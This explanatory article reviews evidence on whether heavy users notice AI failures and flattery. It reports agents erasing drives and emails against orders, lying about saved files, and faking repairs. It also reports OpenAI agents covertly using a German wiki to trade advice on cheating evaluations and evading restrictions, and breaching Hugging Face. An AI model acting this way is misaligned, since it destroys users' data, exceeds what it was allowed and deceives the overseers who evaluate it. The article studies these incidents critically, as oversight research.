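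Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read each report, including the text in any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Jokes and advertisements got 0, and ordinary errors got 1. A claim with no supporting evidence got at most 2, however alarming. Reports with some evidence but a plausible innocent explanation got 3 or 4. To score 5, a report needed a clear transcript or screenshot, and scheming-related behaviour had to be a better explanation than an ordinary mistake. When two scores seemed to fit, the model had to choose the lower one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues kept the reports that scored 5 or more.

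They then removed duplicates, which mattered because 112 of the remaining posts described one event. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, had removed hundreds of emails from its user's inbox despite repeated commands to stop. Software merged posts that used similar wording, or that described the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. It sometimes merged separate events, including six cases of Claude deleting people's data that it treated as one, which the researchers had to separate by hand.

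| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Reports that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. If Opus scored every incident one point too high, only 182 should have qualified.

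The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An agent submitted a change to the library's code, and when Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later published its instructions, which contained no request for anything like that post. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, but he was the agent's target, not its user. The strongest case in the collection therefore does not show that using an AI system helps people notice its failures.

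### What users noticed, and what they inferred

Users needed no experience to detect many of the failures. For example, Google's coding agent Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. Claude Code destroyed a set of online systems that held two and a half years of students' work.

Lies took people longer to discover. One user asked Claude twice whether it had saved some files. Claude said both times that it had, and the user lost the data. An agent running on the Chinese model Kimi pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. For months, Grok, the chatbot on X, invented review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits to its online encyclopedia. The paper does not report how many hours that person spent with Grok, but long experience with the chatbot evidently did not expose the deception quickly.

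These posts are better evidence of what an AI did than of why it did it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have caused the worst harms by misunderstanding instructions or failing to foresee consequences, without pursuing any hidden goal. Some of the more sinister examples depend on what the model said when its user confronted it. One said it had invented the results of a trading test "to sound authoritative". Another said it had faked a repair because it wanted the user to stop being angry. Such confessions are poor evidence of motive, because a sycophantic model may agree with whatever its user accuses it of. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer.

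The collection contains no clear cases of written reasoning that misrepresented how a model reached its answer. The researchers suggest that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment. User reports can only include failures that users noticed, so a failure's absence from the collection is weak evidence that it is rare.

### Can a language model judge the reports?

To check the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Agreement between Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined score was 0.77, the highest of the nine models, so the researchers chose it to do the scoring.

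This does not quite show that Opus was better than a human expert. An average of two people's ratings is steadier than either person's, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, and a model chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new posts.

The small size of the check is a bigger problem, because good reports are so rare. If Opus wrongly gave 5 or more to one in every 400 reports, about 459 of the 183,420 reports would be false positives, roughly half of the 895 that qualified. A sample of 52 posts would probably contain none of these errors, since the expected number is about 0.13. Wrongly rejecting one report in 100 could matter even more, because Opus would then have missed about 1,800 good ones. The check shows that Opus usually ranks posts much as experts do, but not how many of the 698 incidents are real.

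Some of the evidence may also be fake. People can doctor a screenshot, describe an authentic one misleadingly, or leave out the earlier messages that provoked the behaviour. Experiments can also be mistaken for everyday use. The researchers told Opus to mark down reports with these warning signs, and they consider links to shared conversations more reliable than screenshots because users cannot alter them. They did not routinely contact the people who posted, though they suggest doing so for uses that need more certainty. They compare their approach to schemes in which patients report their own reactions to medicines, where nobody can fully verify each report either.

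### Why 0.5% is not the users' error rate

Only about one report in 200 met the standard, but this does not mean that users are wrong 99.5% of the time when they accuse an AI of misbehaving.

Many of the 183,420 posts were not accusations. The first screening deliberately let doubtful material through, so the total can include jokes, which are not user mistakes, as well as general worries about AI and comments on somebody else's experience.

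Other users were probably right but scored low because of the kind of evidence they gave or the kind of failure they reported. Someone may describe a real incident accurately but attach a picture that does not show the conversation. Someone else may correctly report that a chatbot invented a court case, which the rubric treats as an ordinary error. The complaints about Claude Code described earlier are another example. A user who correctly said in the spring of 2026 that it had become forgetful would have scored about 1.

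Opus judged how convincing a post looked, and for most posts nobody checked the logs or asked the developer, so a score of 5 doesn't establish that the user was right either. Estimating the users' error rate would require taking a random sample of posts that make a definite claim about a failure, obtaining the full records, and finding out what happened in each case. The 0.5% mostly shows how much reading it takes to find a well-documented case of one rare kind of failure, which is useful to anyone who wants to run such a service.

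### Are these failures becoming more common?

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, reports rose only 1.7-fold, and the share of them that yielded an incident went from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Posts that mentioned AI alongside a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Growing public interest in scheming, or growing annoyance with AI, therefore does not by itself account for the rise in incidents.

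However, the researchers did not know how many people were using agents, or for how many tasks. OpenClaw and several new models for agents came out during those five months. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, incidents could have risen fivefold with no change in the risk per task. Users may also have become better at documenting incidents, which would raise their reports' scores without any change in the models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention both possibilities, and also that models may have become more inclined to scheme, but they do not claim to have separated these effects.

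The same centre runs a continuing version of the project, the Loss of Control Observatory. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and its total had reached 1,664. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the July cases included agents that imitated their users' writing style to grant themselves permission. Most incidents did no serious harm, but the researchers said a growing proportion involved more severe deception.

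July was not much worse than the end of winter, though. It averaged 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 in the last 32 days of the original study and 5.3 in June, though it may still have been the highest calendar month. Unless the Observatory changed its methods, a count that halves and then doubles within five months probably reflects more than the models' behaviour. The news may have affected July's count. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), and people who had read about it may have been readier to post their own stories.

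### What news reports and app reviews leave out

Older collections rely mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database numbers each incident and links it to press coverage. Its numbers had reached 1697 by late 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically processes news articles and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could have caused harm.

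In less than a year, the Observatory collected almost as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, though it drew on only one social network and covered only one family of failures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database held only a small fraction of the incidents in their study. This is unsurprising, since journalists seldom write about failures as minor as an agent deleting someone's bookmarks.

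The databases also cover many events in which the AI worked as its user wished. One recent entry concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. An MIT analysis found that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that the share of incidents caused deliberately has risen each year. These harms are real, but heavy users have no special opportunity to notice them.

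None of these totals can be read as a rate. In a roundup for May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database's editor warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the staff happened to research. That batch contains many entries from Kosovo because reports of manipulated media around an election there led the editor to search the local press. Automatic processing distorts the totals in other ways. The OECD's monitor turned the news about the Observatory's July figures into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, so it counts more than 300 users' reports as one incident.

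Researchers also rely on language models to sort the entries, as the Observatory does. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with expert reviewers, because nobody reads all the reports by hand. Even when they agree on how to classify a news story, the story itself may be inaccurate.

X's users lean towards technology professionals, so a collection from X probably contains too many coding agents and too few of the chatbots that people use for company or advice. App-store reviews could help fill that gap, because they come from ordinary customers and can describe how a companion app made them feel over several months. But a typical review is a few lines long and includes no conversation, so it would rarely score above 2 under the rubric in *Scheming in the wild*. A count of reviews that mention manipulation can show that customers are complaining about it,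 but a researcher would need their conversations to establish what the app did.

### Who sends in the reports?

None of these collections records how many hours the reporters spend with AI, so none can show whether heavy users notice more than light users. Many of the people in *Scheming in the wild* were probably heavy users, since they had agents working on their code, email and servers, but that would not establish that they were better observers.

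Suppose a tenth of users account for 60% of the hours spent with agents and post 60% of the reports. They would dominate the collection while reporting no more failures per hour than other users. If they posted 80% of the reports, they might be better at noticing failures, use agents for riskier work, or simply enjoy posting. To interpret the reports, a researcher would need to know how many hours all users spent with agents, including those who reported nothing, and have some idea of what they were doing.

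The missing reports could also bias these collections in either direction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that professionals often cannot publish their employer's conversations, so reports from some of the heaviest users would be missing. They also think less technical people may see the same behaviour but not recognise it as worth reporting.

### Failures with no user to notice them

User-reported incidents depend on a user seeing the failure. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly inactive German wiki for programmers, as a message board. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that the activity began in May and that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. The agents exchanged advice on how to cheat on OpenAI's evaluations and avoid its restrictions.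 Nobody was using these agents in the ordinary sense, so no customer could have noticed an odd answer.

A bystander, the site's moderator, noticed the agents' pages and was deleting them in June, but the public heard nothing about it until September. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised activity by agents. They recognised the activity partly by its speed and partly because the messages focused on the kind of technical question that AI companies put in their tests. Spotting the second clue required knowing how evaluators work, which many hours of conversation with ChatGPT would not have taught them.

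Seetharaman and Satter report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that people at OpenAI had known about the failure for weeks. Nolan adds that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses with ties to OpenAI. The company later described the episode as an instance of misalignment, but its statement did not include the date it found out. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but did not disclose when, and no American law required OpenAI to tell the public. If these accounts are right, the developer knew about the failure before any outsider had identified it, contrary to the usual claim that heavy users discover failures first.

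The discovery led to a wider search. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), one volunteer gave an AI agent the odd names and repeated phrases from the wiki and told it to look for them elsewhere. He and others have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a handful of posts. Much of the evidence is unconfirmed, and for most of the sites nobody has established which company's agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) noted that outside researchers were uncovering the extent of the problem, while OpenAI had published details only of the attack on Hugging Face.

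An observatory that searches X for users' screenshots would not have found the wiki, because the agents were running without a user who could take screenshots. The news databases recorded the incident only after the Reuters story, and not very well. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for it. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* places the events in spring 2024, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates their start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines the wiki events with the attack on Hugging Face.

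Developers may have records of far more cases than the public collections contain. In late September 2026, Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour by models. It is unclear how many of these cases were serious, or how many occurred with a user present.

Even a careful user who is present may miss some failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. But no agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of the incidents if developers applied it.

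## Are frequent users measurably better at spotting AI errors?

Unlike a collection of public reports, an experiment can test whether heavy users notice more errors. Ideally, researchers would show heavy and light users the same AI answers, some with planted errors, and count how many errors each group caught. The published studies mostly measure something close to this, such as whether people can recognise AI-written prose or how often they believe AI makes mistakes. Most of those that measure AI use record how often people use it, not for how many hours.

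### Recognising AI-written articles

The best result for frequent users comes from an experiment on prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model wrote each one. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a model had written a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. The readers rated their confidence and explained every decision in a paragraph, but nobody told them which answers were right.

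In the first batch of 60 articles, the five readers who often used AI for writing work correctly identified 92.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and mislabeled 4.0% of the human ones as AI-written. The other four identified 56.7% and mislabeled 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve. Their average confidence was nearly as high, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39 for the frequent users.

The five frequent users then read four more batches, in which the researchers changed the model or tried to disguise its style. For the last batch, the researchers asked the readers what clues they used and told the model to avoid those clues. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong once.

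These figures do not show how good frequent users are in general, because the researchers chose the five people in the group partly by their scores. One of their first five recruits, who edited AI-written text every day, scored almost perfectly. The researchers then looked for similar people and found ten who used AI frequently, had edited its output and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each judged five especially hard articles, and those who got at least four right went on to the full batch. Five people did so, and the four who reached the required 90% joined the first recruit in the group. A frequent user who scored 70% could not have joined, so the group's average was bound to be high.

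The screening is still informative. Someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, so if all ten had guessed, about two would have passed. Getting 54 out of 60 by luck is almost impossible, so at least four of these ten frequent users were very good at the task. The others may have been ordinary, or unlucky on a test of only five articles.

The amount of use does not explain the difference very well. Three of the five experts used AI weekly rather than daily, while one of the four poor readers, who worked in finance, used it every day, though nobody recorded hours. All five experts used AI for writing. The other three poor readers also had jobs involving text, so such a job was not enough. Perhaps the skill takes both a trained eye for prose and a lot of practice reading AI prose, but nine people are too few to be sure.

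One expert, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, also did much worse when the model changed. They caught 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude's, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the disguised ones. They had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often. Without feedback, they couldn't find out that this rule had stopped working. The other four still did well on o1-pro, so a developer who consulted all five would have avoided being misled by this one.

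Recognising that a model wrote an article is also different from recognising a mistake in it, because an AI-written article may be entirely accurate. The experts relied mostly on style, which can be good even in a false article. They mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Russell and colleagues did not investigate whether the articles were true, because accuracy did not seem to be an important clue for these readers. Attention to style might help someone notice a change in how a chatbot writes, such as ChatGPT mentioning goblins more often, but the experiment did not test that.

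Heavy use is not the only way to get this skill. Pangram, a commercial program trained on both human and AI writing, caught as many AI articles as the experts' majority vote did, but wrongly flagged a few more human-written ones. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 researchers and practitioners who work with language models, and they averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. They were more like evaluators than heavy users, and the study had no lay group to compare them with. Their accuracy ranged from 100% on some news articles to about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia entries.

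### A study in which frequent use made no difference

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) expected frequent AI users to be better at telling human writing from AI writing, but found that they were not. The 254 participants, all native speakers of Czech, first reported how often they used AI on an eight-point scale from never to every day. They then saw 17 pairs of short passages that continued the same text, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and had to pick the human one. After each pair, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants whether they had picked correctly.

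People who got this feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. How often people used AI had no significant effect on their accuracy in either group. The researchers concluded that everyday contact with AI does not in itself make people better at the task.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. In the group without feedback, each step up the frequency scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.15. Over the scale's full seven steps, those limits compound to about 0.48 (0.90<sup>7</sup>) and 2.7 (1.15<sup>7</sup>). For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, they correspond to being right 32% and 73% of the time. The study found no sign of an effect, but it could not rule out a large one in either direction.

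Both studies could be right, because Russell and colleagues were looking for the best human detectors, while Milička and colleagues measured an average. If one frequent user in twenty were an expert who was right 95% of the time, and everyone else were right 55% of the time, frequent users would average 57%, and a study of this size would probably not detect the extra two points. The Czech participants also read about 100 words at a time, whereas the American articles usually ran to several hundred, which gave readers more chances to notice a model's habits. Most importantly, Milička and colleagues asked how often people used AI but not what they used it for, so somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes every day would count as a frequent user.

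Feedback probably matters too. The Czech participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, although they found GPT-4o's passage more readable about 70% of the time. Those who received no feedback made more errors when they felt more confident, and did worse than chance when they were most confident. Ordinary chatbot use is unlikely to correct this belief, because users already know which words are the chatbot's and never have to guess and find out they are wrong. Kahneman and Klein warned about this lack of clear feedback. Feedback on seventeen pairs of passages helped participants more than everyday use did, as far as the study could detect, so evaluators who use chatbots less may be able to catch up with brief training.

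People who know about a problem are not reliably better at detecting it. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of AI-written news, people who said they were familiar with fake news were better at judging who had written a text. The correlation was 0.35, so familiarity accounted for about 12% of the variation. But *Industrialized Deception* (2026) summarises related research in which people with more familiarity were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. Participants also became 10.2 percentage points worse at detecting fakes under sustained exposure, apparently because they got tired.

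### Fluent users and invisible failures

Tests with short texts don't capture real conversations, where users can object or ask again. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied a sample of about 27,000 English conversations with ChatGPT between May 2023 and July 2025. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency with AI in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. Other models judged whether anything had gone wrong and whether the failure was visible. A failure is invisible if the conversation seems to end well but the model did not deliver what was needed, for instance when the user accepts a confident but false answer.

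After setting aside two large clusters of unusual conversations, Potts and Sudhof found failures in 64% of conversations with highly fluent users and 24% of those with the least fluent. But 22.1% of the highly fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least fluent. Harder tasks probably explain many of the highly fluent users' extra failures. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

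Fluent users look better when invisible failures are counted as a share of their failures than as a share of all their conversations. If 22.1% of their failures were invisible and failures occurred in 64% of their conversations, then invisible failures affected about 14% of their conversations, compared with about 21% for the least fluent users. But the models also labelled some failures as mixed, or partly visible. Including these raises the figure to about 26% for fluent users and leaves it at about 21% for the least fluent. So fluent users may catch more of their failures and still have at least as many that they partly or wholly miss.

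The result is also partly circular, because questioning an answer both counts as fluent behaviour and makes the failure visible. Claude rated fluency by what users did in the conversation. Refining a request over several turns also counted as fluent, and passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low fluency. Suppose two people get the same wrong answer and both realise it. One tells the model it is wrong and asks it to try again, while the other closes the window and looks the answer up in a book. The first will tend to look more fluent, and only the first conversation will show a visible failure, although both people noticed the error.

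Potts and Sudhof also used statistical models to control for the task's complexity and the conversation's length and subject. Each step up in fluency still doubled the odds that a failure was visible. These controls do not remove the circularity, because the fluency rating and the visibility judgement depend on the same messages. Each step up in fluency raised the odds that the conversation succeeded by only about 12%.

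The study did not measure how much anyone used AI. Potts and Sudhof write about what happens "as users gain experience with AI", but they rated single conversations and did not follow anybody over time. A programmer who uses AI all day would count as barely fluent in a conversation where they accept its first suggestion for dinner, and a beginner who argues with the chatbot, perhaps out of distrust, might be rated highly. The findings are a good reason to question AI answers, but they don't show that people learn to do so through long use.

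### Which failures come to mind

People are more likely to notice a failure if they know it can happen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 American adults about an imaginary chatbot. Each person read one of 24 scenarios, many based on real incidents. In one, the user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks the chatbot for a recipe. Some participants were asked to suggest what could go wrong. Others were told what did go wrong (here, the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and estimated how likely something similar was in real life.

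When people had to suggest a failure themselves, 27.8% of their answers mentioned poor-quality output and 26.7% invented facts. They seldom mentioned problems that begin before anyone types a question, such as developers misusing personal data or failing to explain what a model cannot do. Li and colleagues think this reflects experience, because users see a model's answers but not how the company built the model.

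People who did not use AI were more likely than users to raise problems with data collection. They may have noticed something that users overlook, or they may avoid AI because they already object to how companies collect data. Either way, people did not learn about this kind of problem from hours of use.

The survey is weaker evidence about heavy users in particular. About 93% of participants used at least one AI tool, and 57% of those users described themselves as proficient, but self-rated proficiency does not measure how much time they spend using AI. Naming a possible failure is also easier than spotting one. Nearly everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, but knowing this is not enough to identify which sentence is invented.

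A larger survey with a similar limit, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), questioned 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Some of the researchers work for Google. Seventy per cent of respondents thought that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. After allowing for familiarity and attitudes, the researchers found no clear difference between users and non-users in whether they thought AI often makes mistakes. The odds of believing this were 2.6 times as high among people who called themselves very familiar with AI as among those unfamiliar with it. They were 4.6 times as high among people who were very concerned about AI as among those who were not, so the belief may reflect worry as much as knowledge. The survey also compared any use with none, which puts someone who tried a chatbot twice in the same group as someone who uses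 it all day.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who use AI for work can misjudge whether it helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

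The trial measured time, not missed errors, so the developers may have been good at catching the AI's mistakes. But people can notice each mistake and still misjudge how much time they lost to mistakes overall. The same problem could affect complaints about gradual decline, which also depend on adding up many small experiences from memory.

These programmers were experienced, and most had used language models before, but more than half were new to Cursor, the coding program that most of them used in the trial. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, but we cannot tell from one person whether practice was the reason.

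METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although both margins of error included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they especially wanted to use AI for, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. The developers' 2025 belief that AI made them faster may therefore have since become true. Their impressions are still poor evidence, because they held the same belief when it was false.

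### Confidence, trust and checking

Frequent use may make people surer of their judgement than they should be. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 short videos each, half of them AI-generated. Participants identified 62.5% correctly. On average they predicted their scores well but overestimated their rank relative to other people by 12.8 percentile points. Those who used AI more were more overconfident about their score, their rank and their individual answers.

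Xue and colleagues measured use only roughly, though. They asked how often people used each of ten AI tools on a five-point scale, and averaged the answers. If "never" scores 1, a person who uses ChatGPT constantly and nothing else gets 1.4, while someone who occasionally uses all ten gets 2. The result may therefore apply more to people who like trying AI tools than to people who spend many hours with one.

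A model's confidence may be part of the reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became more confident in their own judgement when an AI system expressed confidence, and stayed that way after they stopped using it. Feedback reduced the effect without removing it. But people can be overconfident without frequent use, as Russell's four poor readers were.

In the video study, people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's ratings of their own AI literacy do not match their results on objective measures. This is a problem for anyone who recruits testers by asking how much they know about AI.

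It is less clear whether use makes people trust AI more. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people who used AI only for personal tasks had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results compared with non-users. People who used it only at work showed no clear difference, and the result for people who did both fell just short of statistical significance. Li and colleagues found that users had much more favourable opinions of AI than non-users. But both surveys questioned people only once, and people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it.

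Use can also make people more cautious, because it gives them more chances to encounter errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) found that 68% of participants had come across invented facts, while 14% were unsure, some of them because they rarely used AI. Some of the people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) had expected ChatGPT to be very accurate and became more careful after noticing its mistakes. Most said they could usually tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they knew, but their estimate leaves out the errors they missed.

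Kelley and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the people they asked about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. They also note that few studies have looked at how people check AI in everyday life. In one such study, office workers said they compared answers with other sources but that lack of time got in the way. Lack of time should affect heavy users most. If checking an answer takes five minutes, someone who asks five questions a week can check them all in 25 minutes, while someone who asks fifty a day would need more than four hours every day. Heavy users therefore almost have to check a smaller share of the answers they get, even if they check more in total and have learned which ones are risky.

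### Skills that improve with use

The evidence is strongest for recognising AI prose, and only among people who work with such prose. The comparison was between people who already differed, so it doesn't prove that practice gave them the skill. Those with a good ear for style may have been drawn to editing AI text in the first place.

Practice seems to help people write better prompts. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), students doing data science homework wrote clearer prompts after seeing demonstrations and having more time. They still found it hard to evaluate the model's output, and their technical experience remained the best predictor of success. If this is typical, people can get better at prompting a model without getting much better at judging the results.

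None of these studies tested whether more hours of use help people catch false statements in AI answers, notice a gradual decline or work out its cause. A direct test would be feasible because AI companies have records of how much each customer uses their products. With customers' permission, a researcher could choose heavy and light users who do the same job and show them the same answers, some with planted errors. How people judge the correct answers would matter as much as how they judge the wrong ones, because someone who objects to everything will catch every error. To find out whether use itself creates the skill, the researcher would also need to pick some light users at random, have them use AI for several hours a day, and test everyone again a few months later. The test would need repeating with each new model, because the copyeditor who recognised all of Claude's articles recognised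 only one in six of o1-pro's.

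## Can heavy users detect flattery and manipulation aimed at themselves?

Flattery gives people misleading feedback and also affects the judgement they need to notice it. A programmer whose program crashes still knows what a working program looks like, but someone whose chatbot praises a weak business plan may think more highly of the plan as a result, and so see less reason to consider the praise excessive.

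Many hours of use may not help a user detect flattery. In a made-up example, an honest adviser would praise 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and a chatbot has praised all ten plans that a user has shown it. If the user thinks that about half of the plans were good, the chance that an honest adviser would praise any one plan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. The chance of praise for all ten is 0.55<sup>10</sup>, about 1 in 400, so the user has strong evidence of flattery. But if the user thinks that all ten plans were good, the chance is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, and the praise gives little reason for suspicion. A heavy user has more compliments to go on, but has to judge them using their own opinion of their work, which the compliments may have raised.

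A chatbot can also mislead people this way without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked people to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "even numbers" and someone suspects "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that offers 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24 is giving correct examples, but they all fit the mistaken theory too, so checking each one for errors would not help. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot behaved just like one told to confirm the user's guess. Of the people who instead saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used the ordinary chatbot.

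### Agreement that looks like objectivity

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery about real quarrels. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 American adults recalled a conflict with another person and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the model, one instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable.

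People who got the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Participants frequently called the agreeable model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that remarks about objectivity were about equally common in both groups. Each version's verdict was fixed before the conversation began, so neither was objective, and many participants evidently failed to recognise a bias in either direction.

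*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found a more lopsided result in political conversations, across three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them and saw them as unbiased, but saw chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Participants also became more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. These effects make the ten compliments in the example above harder to recognize as flattery.

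Ordinary chatbots may already flatter users about as much as users like. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 398 people to one of four versions of the same OpenAI model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. In a separate test without participants, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to change its answers. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants' ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, and they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. However, people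 discussing a policy such as a four-day working week have little chance to find out how often a model gives way on matters of fact.

People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used a questionnaire about excessive agreement, and participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But when 24 people used both kinds of chatbot for a technical task in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 12 said they had noticed no difference. One participant brought a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which explained the real problem. The participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot unreliable for disagreeing.

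### Does experience with AI protect people?

All these comparisons are between kinds of chatbot, not between heavy and light users. Cheng and colleagues did ask participants how often they used AI and how many different models they used. They report that the effects of flattery remained after they controlled for familiarity with AI, but that only concerns the average effect. If experience protects people, the effect should be smaller among frequent users. The researchers found no significant difference between frequent and infrequent users in how flattery affected trust, quality or willingness to return, but an experiment with 800 people can easily miss a modest difference between subgroups, and nobody recorded hours of use.

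The best evidence in frequent users' favour comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument for the person's leaning than one against it. Even so, the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because the chatbot also told people things they had not considered. The gap shrank more among people who used AI at least once a week (p = 0.02).

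Regular users were therefore not more easily flattered into sticking with their first idea, and may have been less so. But Conlon and Schwardmann did not test whether they noticed the flattery. Regular users may be better at extracting information from an answer, or more willing to follow a chatbot's advice. The result could also be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann divided their participants in five ways, and if the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>) of at least one result this strong when no real difference existed. Weekly use is also a very low threshold for counting someone as a regular user. People who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI were affected about as much as everyone else.

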